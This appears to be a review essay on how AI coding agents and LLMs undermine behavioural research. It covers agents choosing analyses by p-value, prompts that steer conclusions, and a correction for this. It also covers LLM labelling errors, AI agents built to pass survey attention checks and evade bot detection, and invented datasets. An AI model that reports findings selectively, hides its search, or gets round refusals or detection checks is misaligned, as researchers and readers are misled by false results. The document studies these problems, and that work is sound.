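A precise question limits the analyses an AI agent might try, but still leaves it some choice. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tracked an agent's steps on a well-known economics dataset, David Card and Alan Krueger's survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. They asked GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, to compare the change in employment in the two states and to lead with the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. They ran it about 3,000 times on random sets of 150 restaurants.

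Nearly every run began with the agent inspecting the data. In 97.9% of runs it tried at least one analysis before saving any script, so it had seen results before it settled on a method. It then had to choose whether to measure employment as full-time-equivalent staff with or without managers, full-time staff only, or total headcount, and whether to control for the restaurant chain.

To find out what drove these choices, Gunsilius and colleagues refitted each final model with the options the agent had not chosen. The agent chose an option 2 to 12.6 times as often when that option gave the lowest p-value. It also had a default staffing measure, full-time-equivalent staff without managers, which it used 39% of the time even when another measure gave a stronger result. In about a quarter of runs, it changed the analysis script after it had started writing the report. The reported p-values bunched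 just below 0.05.

That prompt openly asked for a strong result. In another test, the researchers posed as a think tank that favoured immigration and asked for a brief on whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state. The agent fitted the same regression to six survey questions about what governments should provide. It led with the question about support for the unemployed because that one had the clearest negative estimate, and in its log it described the extra regressions as a "breadth check". The finding went against the client's position, so the agent had not selected it to please the client.

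Selective reporting can distort a p-value even when an agent only tends to favour lower p-values. Suppose an agent can report one of two outcomes, neither of which has a real effect, and it reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that outcome's p-value. It reports the first outcome half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time on average when that outcome is significant at the 5% level. So 0.05 × 0.975 / 0.5, or 9.75%, of its reports of the first outcome are false positives. This is nearly double the expected 5%, even though the test is correct and the agent runs it correctly.

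### Compelling findings in data with no effects

To measure how large the distortion can get, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment-support programme. Each trial randomly assigned half of its 2,000 participants to the programme and measured nine outcomes, including earnings and psychological distress, at 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The agent had to use a set type of regression but could choose the outcome, follow-up, subgroup and control variables. Even without subgroup analyses, 18 independent tests would give at least one significant result 60% of the time.

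Each agent was prompted to provide "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, encouraged to explore, and asked to explain its choice and discuss the alternatives. GPT-6-Luna led with a significant but false result in 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

The agent also produced false positives with real data. The researchers took data from three published economics experiments, including an online survey about ethical shopping, and either shuffled who had received the treatment or added a fictitious one. GPT-6-Luna led with a significant result in 97% of these datasets. The false positives came from the agent's choice of which analysis to report, rather than from faults in the analyses themselves. When the researchers ran the agent's saved code on new simulated data with no effects, it gave significant results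 only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as a valid test should.

The table below uses the first section's 100 hypotheses, of which 25 are true, but replaces the 5% false-positive rate with the agents' rates. A search also finds more true effects, so the table gives figures both for the original 50% power and for a search that finds all 25.

| How researchers test the 100 hypotheses | False positives | True effects found | False share of significant results |
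|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test each | 3.75 | 12.5 | 23% |
| Agent with a 54% rate, power unchanged | 40.5 | 12.5 | 76% |
| Agent with a 54% rate, every true effect found | 40.5 | 25 | 62% |
| Agent with a 98% rate, every true effect found | 73.5 | 25 | 75% |
| One hypothesis in five tested by an agent with a 54% rate | 11.1 | 12.5 to 15 | 43% to 47% |

So with the best-behaved of the four agents, between 62% and 76% of the significant results would be false. The lower figure is probably closer, because agents that search for findings rarely fail to find one. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the programme a real effect on employment, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in every dataset. But in 12 of the 99 datasets with the smaller effect, its headline result was for an outcome that the programme had not changed.

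The last row shows that a minority can do a lot of damage. Honest researchers get mostly nonsignificant results, which journals seldom publish, so a few researchers who nearly always have a significant result to submit produce a large share of the literature.

These rates are not estimates of what is happening in behavioural science. The 54% comes from a prompt that asked for a finding and let the agent pick the question. An agent that ran one fully specified analysis would get a false positive 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which found something significant in 74% of the simulated trials, did not select on significance in the minimum-wage data. Comparing the agents only with honest researchers is also unfair. In the 2011 simulations, a researcher who combined four common practices got a false positive 60.7% of the time, more often than Opus 5.5 did.

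Agents have reduced the effort needed to try many analyses. In another experiment, an agent took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit roughly 100 models and pick one. How much agents add to the problem therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers were already searching through possible analyses by hand, which nobody knows.

### Correcting the p-value by replaying the agent

A person cannot forget a dataset and analyse it again with fresh eyes. An agent can, because the model remembers nothing from one session to the next. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how far an agent's choice depended on the result, and to correct the p-value accordingly:

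1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports an analysis with p-value *u*, and saves code that reruns only that analysis.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data, in the simulations 10% of the participants each, and runs the saved code on all of them. This costs almost nothing.
3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into those where the analysis gives a p-value of *u* or lower, and the rest.
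4. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original prompt and a subsample from one group or the other. Each completes its own analysis, then checks whether it matches the original one.
5. The researcher compares the share of matches in the favourable group, *a*₁, with the share in the rest, *a*₀.

The corrected p-value is

p = u·a₁ / [u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀]

If there is no effect, the analysis gives a p-value of *u* or lower in a fraction *u* of datasets. The numerator is therefore the chance that the analysis gives a p-value this low and the agent picks it, and the denominator is the chance that the agent picks it at all. If the agent ignores the results, *a*₁ equals *a*₀ and the formula leaves *u* unchanged.

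In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna's original finding had a p-value of 0.025. Fresh copies of the model chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which raises the p-value to 0.043. This figure is uncertain because the number of replays is limited, and since its upper bound is 0.052, the finding no longer passes the test.

The correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials and from 97% to 5.9% in the three real datasets. It also reduced power. The corrected test detected a real effect 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a planned test. A researcher who knows in advance what to test should still use a planned test.

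The method has other limits. It needed 640 replays per finding to reach 5.1%. It gives no estimate when the agent never picks the same analysis twice, which happened in 19 of 99 simulated datasets. It relies on agents to describe their own analyses truthfully. Most importantly, it assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt before seeing any results. If the researcher dislikes the first answer and asks the agent to look again, the replays do not capture that second round of selection. The correction also requires the data, the exact prompt and the same model, so someone who has only the manuscript cannot run it.

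### How much the prompt matters

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using prompts that ranged from neutral to pressing for a result. Neutral prompts and prompts that hinted at a preferred direction changed the estimates only modestly. The agents refused crude requests to p-hack and inflated their estimates only when explicit prompts got round those refusals.

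In a many-analysts project, 73 human teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and Codex on the same task 20 times each, which allows a closer comparison between agents and people. Under a neutral prompt, the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams'. Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run, while Codex and a sample of the human teams fitted 16 to 18.

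The researchers then gave the agents an anti-immigration researcher's prior belief. The agents changed their methods, but their estimates and conclusions stayed roughly the same, whereas human researchers with such views had reached more negative estimates. When the agents were explicitly told to look for support, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its reports that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. This was because it left out the rule that normally turned estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. This change occurred in only one of the two agents.

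In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that a prompt could alter the analysis too. They collected 4,946 runs from four models on three datasets, with one fixed hypothesis for each dataset. One dataset came from a project in which 29 human teams had tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Each agent received one of five roles. Agents told to look for supporting analyses declared the hypothesis supported more often than those told that it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Simply telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made much less difference.

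Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an AI agent a belief could be enough to change the results it reported. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, one of them from psychology (whether social media harms teenagers' mental health). They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and had each fit 100 models over ten rounds before choosing one to report. On a question about immigration, the gap between the results of agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap among 42 human teams whose views on immigration were known. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures so that there was no real effect to find.

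In the logs, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results in the first round, and the gap arose later. After seeing a small negative association, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and added controls for them. Each then reported a final model that was closer to its assigned belief than the average model in its last round.

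Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same model and got nearly the same gap, but the gap disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. None of the newer agents reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. Yet GPT-6-Luna is the model that found something significant in 98% of the datasets with no effects. Newer agents seem less swayed by a researcher's opinions than by a request for a finding, which is the more common kind of prompt.

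It is unclear whether more capable models select results less. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested 14 models on simulated data about hospital mergers with known true effects. The models that most often reached the right conclusion under a neutral prompt were often the ones whose conclusions changed most when the prompt hinted at a desired result. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can produce more defensible analyses also has more ways to reach the answer someone wants. In the simulated trials of Gunsilius and colleagues, the stronger model from each company led with a false finding less often than the weaker one. Gunsilius and colleagues used newer models and a different measure, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but findings about one generation of models are poor evidence about the next.

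### Could a reader find fault with the analyses?

Miao and colleagues tested whether reviewers would find anything wrong with the 160 final analyses their agents reported. A second AI system read a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a paper's methods section, and looked for any error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137, or 86%. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, without knowing an AI had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis in 31 of the 40 cases, or 78%.

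A single reviewer found a major error 31% of the time, though reviewers often disagreed about which analyses had one. The AI reviewer passed agents with opposing beliefs at similar rates, so its objections did not help tell the two sides apart. Analyses that followed the agents' assigned beliefs looked sound, even when they reached opposite conclusions about the same data.

The minimum-wage runs are even harder to fault. A stronger model reviewed the code and stated method of each run, with the results removed, and passed 98.5% of them. The pass rate was 99.5% after another company's model audited those verdicts. Yet the agent had chosen its employment measure partly because of that measure's p-value. Reviewing each analysis on its own cannot reveal this, because every option was a reasonable way to count employees.

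If reviewers reject p-hacked analyses no more often than honest ones, peer review screens out p-hacking no better than random rejection would. More capable agents could worsen the problem, because they make fewer of the visible mistakes that give reviewers a reason to reject a paper.

Checking an agent's whole session catches much more than checking only its result, but reviewers do not normally receive transcripts. Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read each run's complete transcript, including the code and its output. It excluded 53% and 57% of the runs in the two groups told to look for support, compared with 21% to 23% in the other groups. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the exclusion rate rose from 5% under a neutral prompt to 48% under the strongest pressure. Agents in different roles still reached different conclusions in the runs that passed.

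The overstated conclusions that Alizadeh and colleagues observed are easier to spot, since a reader can compare them with the estimates. But reviewers may still miss the mismatch, as most did in the invented migraine trial.

Miao and colleagues propose a test that needs no transcript. They run many agents with different beliefs on a paper's data, keep every analysis that passes review, and calculate an m-value, which measures how extreme the published result is compared with the agents' results. The test cost about $100 for the immigration question. There, 13.5% of the human teams' results fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' results, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had reported typical analyses. Among the teams' significant results, the figure was 40%.

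These numbers are a reminder that people select too, but they depend on which agents are used for comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with more extreme beliefs would make an extreme finding look ordinary. A selected result also need not be unusual. In the think-tank example, the m-value was an unremarkable 0.23, although replays showed that the agent chose its analysis about 2.4 times as often when the result looked at least as strong.

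It is also hard to know what to conclude from hundreds of analyses. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a researcher describes having Claude Code reproduce one of their own studies and extend it with many alternative analyses. The study examined how people label images when they see a model's uncertainty. The researcher worries that nuance will be lost because the alternatives are now easy to run but still hard to interpret.

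### What agents refuse and disclose

The strongest counterevidence is that agents often report what they have done. In the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined in 97.1% of runs to lead with the most statistically compelling result. In one run it wrote that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence. It also chose the same analysis in about 90% of subsamples, whether or not the result was favourable. It sometimes identified the famous dataset, but it behaved almost the same when the researchers disguised the data.

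In the trials with no effects, the agents were less restrained but not secretive. Gunsilius and colleagues had a model read the opening of each report, its first 800 characters, and then the whole text. The last three columns cover only the reports that led with a significant result:

| Agent | Led with a significant result | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Opening said the finding fails | Report corrected for multiple tests |
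|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 1% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 18% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 65% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 54% | 96% |

Someone who read the Claude or Sol reports to the end would nearly always have found a correction for multiple testing. These three agents typically reported running more than 300 tests, and a standard correction for that many requires a p-value below about 0.00016, which few chance findings reach. But a hurried researcher who dropped a finding only when its failure was stated at the start of the report would still have a false positive about 25% of the time with either Claude model, five times the stated rate. None of the agents gave the corrected p-value when asked for the number behind the headline finding.

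Agents' corrections for the number of models they tried are also unreliable. When GPT-6.1-Sol analysed the full minimum-wage data, it counted 26 models and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsets of the same data it counted between 6 and 194 models, so whether a finding survives correction depends on how many models the agent happened to try. Such corrections can also discard true effects. Among 49 simulated datasets that had a real effect and for which Sol had reported the same analysis, Sol's own corrections kept 30 of the findings, while a correction based on how often the agent selects that analysis kept 39.

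An agent's report of the tests it ran goes to the researcher who prompted it. Unless the journal requires an account of the search, that researcher decides whether the manuscript sent to reviewers mentions the 300 other tests. Someone who p-hacks by hand can honestly lose track of how many analyses came before the one that worked, but a researcher with an agent's report has the number in writing and can still leave it out.

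## Data produced by language models

The agents in the last section analysed data that people had collected, but LLMs can also produce the data. Researchers use them to label texts, survey participants use them to write answers, and a dishonest researcher can use one to invent a whole dataset. Peer review is a weak defence against problems in such data because reviewers usually read a description of the data rather than the data itself. Rerunning the analysis doesn't help much either, since it starts from the same dataset.

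### Labels that change the conclusion

Behavioural scientists often have to turn texts into numbers before they can test a hypothesis. To find out whether Conservative election manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, a researcher has to label every sentence as left or right. Trained students used to do this work, and LLMs now do it much faster.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a study's conclusion changes when language models label its texts instead of people. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as identifying emotion, ideology or topic, for which human labels already existed. They had 18 models label the same texts, using five to seven reasonable prompts for each task, and obtained 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two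 groups of texts, first with the human labels and then with the labels from every combination of model and prompt. They define LLM hacking as reaching a wrong conclusion because of a model's labels, whether or not anyone intended it.

| Source of labels | False positives where human labels gave no significant difference | Missed, where human labels gave one | Reversed, where human labels gave one |
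|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, large version | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, smallest version | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

If hypotheses with and without a difference are counted equally, GPT-4o led to the wrong conclusion 31% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Even when the conclusion was right, the estimated effect size was off by 41% on average.

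Random labels gave far fewer false positives than any LLM. Random mistakes mostly hide differences, but a model can create a difference by making more mistakes in one group of texts than in the other. Suppose the Conservative and Labour manifestos each have 1,000 sentences, of which 300 are right-wing. A model recognises 95% of the right-wing sentences from the Conservatives but only 80% of those from Labour, and labels all the other sentences correctly. It labels 96% of all the sentences correctly, but it classifies 28.5% of the Conservative sentences and 24% of the Labour ones as right-wing, a significant difference (p = 0.02) where none exists. The p-value would be much smaller with ten times as many sentences, because more data reduce random error but not this bias.

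A paper can report high labelling accuracy and still reach the wrong conclusion. On one real task, Baumann and colleagues found a model and prompt that scored 0.96 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure but gave the wrong answer for 16% of hypotheses. Of 85 papers that recommended LLMs for labelling, 48 ignored validation.

Some of the errors are less serious than they sound. Baumann and colleagues treat the result from human labels as correct, so a p-value of 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with model labels counts as a false positive, and errors were most common near the significance threshold. The models they tested are also one or two generations old, and current ones probably label better. On the other hand, they left out texts on which human coders disagreed, and those are probably hard for models too.

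Still, GPT-4o's error rates are high enough to matter. In the first section's example, 100 hypotheses gave about 16 significant results and 84 nonsignificant ones. With these error rates, about 22 of the 84 would become significant and only about 10 of the 16 would remain significant. Human labels would not support roughly two thirds of the resulting significant findings.

Researchers can also produce such errors deliberately. A researcher who tried every model and prompt in the study and reported the most convenient result could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, or for 69.7% using only the seven best models. Students can label a large set of texts only once or twice, but rerunning a model with a new prompt is easy. This search happens before the statistical analysis, so a reviewer who opens the shared files finds only one labelled dataset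 and a correct regression.

Human labels are the best protection against false positives. Baumann and colleagues got a false-positive rate of about 10% using only 100 human-labelled texts, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. But a test on 100 texts has little power. Statistical methods that use a human-labelled subset to correct for the model's mistakes reduced the false-positive rate to the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

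### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. With LLM labels the texts and the model are both already available, so a researcher can try fifty prompts and then preregister the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that no company has released yet:

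1. The researcher develops the prompt, settings and analysis on existing models.
2. The researcher preregisters all of them, along with a rule for which future models qualify, precise enough for an outsider to apply.
3. The researcher waits for the first qualifying model.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

The proposal relies on the fact that a prompt pushing one model towards the desired answer often fails to do so with another. Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to identify which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written (none were). In the other, they had to say which of two consecutive days in each of 100 food diaries had fewer calories (the later day did in about half of the diaries). Seemingly trivial choices affected the results. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of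 the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 11 to 13 of them when it received them in batches of ten.

The researchers tested 20 models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings, and counted a hack whenever a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time. Of the 23 hacks on the reviews, 17 failed on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 on the diaries. The researchers also preregistered the experiment six days before the first qualifying model came out, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

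These figures partly reflect a loose definition of a hack. With 100 diaries, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% accuracy about 31% of the time. Across all models and settings, 24% of the diary runs reached it, and a combination that reached it on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time. Searching on old models therefore gave almost no advantage on the new one, as the proposal requires. But the remaining false-positive rate depends on how strict the final test is, and a conventional 5% test on the diaries would have required 59% accuracy.

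The delay is short, with a median of 10 days for a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026. The greater drawback is that researchers give up the choice of model, although the rule can require a minimum benchmark score. The proposal also does not correct errors that models share. If every model is worse at recognising Labour's right-wing sentences, the next one will produce the same false difference even though the study was preregistered.

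### AI-written survey answers

Many behavioural studies recruit people who complete questionnaires online for a small payment, and a participant can have an LLM do the work. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent to test how well an LLM could do this. For each run, Westwood gave OpenAI's o4-mini a random age, education, income and home state, and a memory of its earlier answers. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which researchers include to catch participants who are not reading. It also got past logic puzzles and questions meant to expose a machine.

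The model's answers were consistent with the person it was imitating. It answered 95.5% of questions about state capitals correctly when imitating someone with a postgraduate degree, and 30% when imitating someone who had not finished school. As someone over 65, it reported having children but spending no time at their sports matches. Researchers who check such data will therefore find few contradictions.

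The agent could also guess the researcher's hypothesis and give answers that support it. Suppose a study has 100 participants in each of two groups and the treatment does nothing. One participant in ten is an agent that guesses the hypothesis and answers one standard deviation above average in the treatment group and one below in the control group. The study will then find a significant effect about 27% of the time instead of 5%. With 500 participants per group, it will do so about 86% of the time. A replication that recruits from the same panel could find the same false effect. These numbers are illustrative, and Westwood showed that an agent can answer this way, not that agents in real studies do. An agent that ignores the treatment instead dilutes real differences, much as a person clicking at random does.

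How much damage this does depends on how common such agents are. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried twelve detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents. They kept the five tests that people almost never failed and agents often did, and then ran the survey on seven platforms:

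| Where respondents came from | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, via CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate. Some of the failures probably came from people who looked up or pasted in answers. Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as much more acceptable than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the flagged responses.

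More capable agents might go unnoticed, in which case these rates are too low. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught every agent whose designer did not know what the tests were. One designer who knew all the tests built an agent that they never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. The panels are protected for now because such an agent loses money, but that protection depends on the price of running a model, which is falling quickly, and on researchers keeping their tests secret.

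Panel companies say the threat is exaggerated. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded preprint in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked machine-written, compared with 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Even the flagged responses were so poor that the researchers attributed them to old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. The sample was also limited to participants with high approval ratings, who are presumably less likely to cheat.

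*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), a letter that *PNAS* rejected, argues that Westwood's agent only completed surveys that a person had handed to it. To do damage at scale, agents would also have to open accounts, build up a credible history and avoid the checks that platforms run across many surveys. One of the letter's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction between completing a survey and operating undetected on a platform is sound, and the low failure rates on Prolific fit it. The letter also criticises Westwood for withholding the agent's code, which prevents independent tests of the claims, though publishing the code would give cheats a working tool.

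People who use AI for some of their answers are a more common problem, and the platforms' identity checks do not stop them. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. One research group reports in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) that up to 45% of submissions to some of its studies were evidently AI-mediated, including one in which the participant said it did not experience confusion in the way humans do.

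In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors of AI-written text easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than guessing when an AI agent imitated a whole respondent. Combining several clues from a respondent's behaviour worked better, though targeted prompting could remove any single clue. Online experiments may be affected too. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) found that several of the 39 participants in a reaction-time experiment gave responses that looked more like simulated data than human performance. This is weak evidence of AI use, because most experiments have a few odd participants.

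Online samples were unreliable before LLMs. Litman, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, traced many apparent bots to people in other countries who knew little English and wanted the payment. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents generally improves data but that no single method does it reliably. LLMs change the kind of bad data. Someone who barely reads English often fails an attention check, and the researcher drops them. With an LLM, the same person passes and stays in the sample. A reviewer will be reassured to read that a study excluded everyone who failed two attention checks, even though those checks no longer catch such respondents.

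### Invented datasets

In the survey case the researcher is deceived, but researchers can also use a model to invent data. Stapel fabricated data without AI, and anyone who can write a few lines of code can generate random numbers with an effect built in. But LLMs lower the skill required, and they can produce material that was once laborious to fake, such as hundreds of free-text answers in different voices.

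The best-known demonstration comes from medicine. Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare (*JAMA Ophthalmology*, 2023) asked GPT-4 for trial data showing that one cornea operation worked better than another, and it produced records for hundreds of patients showing that result. Two biostatisticians who screened the data for *Nature* found patients whose recorded sex did not match their names, and no correlation between measurements of the same eyes before and after surgery.

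The checks worked on one dataset from a 2023 model because the model had not reproduced regularities found in real data. Editing a spreadsheet by hand also disturbs such regularities, as happened when someone altered the grades in the deadlines study. A more capable model can draw all its numbers from one consistent statistical description of the study, which leaves much less for a forensic check to find. No one knows how well the checks perform on datasets from current models. The number of such datasets already in journals is also unknown, because a successful fake looks like any other study. Evidence from outside the dataset, such as records of payments to participants, is harder to invent.

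Hosseini, Horbach and colleagues (2025), in *Open Science at the generative AI turn*, expect LLMs to help paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them. LLMs remove much of the substantial expense of running a mill and most of the nonsensical phrases that often gave fabricated manuscripts away. Hosseini and colleagues also think that AI may help to find irregularities in shared data that point to error or fraud, so the net effect on detection is uncertain. For individual researchers, lack of skill was probably never the main barrier to fraud, so LLMs may increase invented data less than they increase the other two problems.

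### Openly simulated participants

Some researchers disclose that they used an LLM to simulate participants, so reviewers can judge the method, which has legitimate uses. In the simplest version, the model answers as a person of a given age, sex and political party. In a more elaborate version, called a "digital twin", the model receives a real person's earlier answers and predicts their answers to new questions.

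Language models often predict survey answers poorly. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, found that digital twins did badly at estimating public opinion, especially among Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), they found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less familiar questions. They wrote for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, but Pew's findings are similar.

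Morris and colleagues also increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, but the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Significance tests on simulated data can therefore be misleading. Simulated participants cost almost nothing, so a researcher can add them until any difference is significant, but the p-value then describes the model's responses and not human behaviour.

Replicating a simulated study does not show that its results hold for people. In *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr describe repeating a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with real respondents from Prolific and simulated ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at matching people. A literature based on such samples could have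 a high replication rate and still be wrong about human behaviour.

Simulation is more useful before a study than in place of one. A researcher can use it to find confusing questions, or to choose which of twenty possible messages to test on people. It is less suitable for deciding how many people to recruit. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reviews studies finding that simulations often get the direction of an experimental effect right but overstate its size. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so if the simulated effect is twice the real one, the researcher will recruit a quarter of the people needed.

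Simulated answers can also add precision to a real survey, provided that some real people answer the same questions. Suppose a model predicts the answers of 10,000 people and finds 62% support for a policy. For 500 people who also took the survey, it predicted 60%, but only 52% of them expressed support. The model overestimates by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%. The variance of this estimate is approximately

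variance of the predictions / 10,000 + variance of the prediction errors / 500

If a model predicts 80% of individual answers correctly, an estimate from 10,000 simulated respondents, corrected using 500 real answers, is about as precise as a survey of 600 people. The simulated respondents therefore add about as much precision as 100 more real ones. If the model predicts only 70% correctly, the corrected estimate is less precise than the 500 real answers alone, unless the researcher gives the predictions less weight.

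## More papers for the same number of reviewers

LLMs have also made papers easier to write, whatever data and analysis they use. The resulting extra submissions will raise the share of published papers that are flawed if they are worse than earlier submissions, or if reviewers have less time for each paper and miss more flaws.

### How many more papers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online without waiting for a journal, from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts to learn which words it tends to use, and counted authors as LLM users from the first paper whose abstract showed the same pattern. From then on, these authors posted more papers than similar authors who showed no sign of LLM use. The difference was 36.2% on arXiv (mostly physics,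 mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). It was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 88.9% on SSRN, probably because LLMs save the most work for people who write in a second language.

The study does not establish that LLMs caused the increase. Authors post more papers in productive periods, which gives the detector more chances to find LLM use, so some of the authors it flagged might have sped up without LLMs. The data also end before coding agents became common.

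The management journal *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023, according to *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), an editorial by its AI task force. The psychology journal *Cyberpsychology* received 780 submissions in 2025, 55% more than the year before, and 507 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026). In *An Explosion of Submissions*, Meijer and Webster (2026) report that submissions to their journal, *Information Polity*, have more than doubled since 2023.

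Submissions have also risen in other fields. ScholarOne, a manuscript system used by many journals, recorded 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Dahl (2026), who manages the system, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News* that submissions grew 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 manuscripts in the same quarter of 2025, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Part of that gap is an artefact, because small journals that have an unusually quiet quarter tend to receive more manuscripts the next time.

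### What polished prose used to show

A well-written manuscript used to take a lot of time, and authors who wrote carefully had often done careful research. Editors and reviewers could therefore use the writing as a rough guide to the quality of the research. An LLM can now write fluent text about a careless study as easily as about a careful one.

Kusumegi and colleagues looked for this change using the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on sentence and word length. Among preprints with no sign of LLM use, those with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among LLM-assisted preprints, those with more complex prose were less likely to have done so. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

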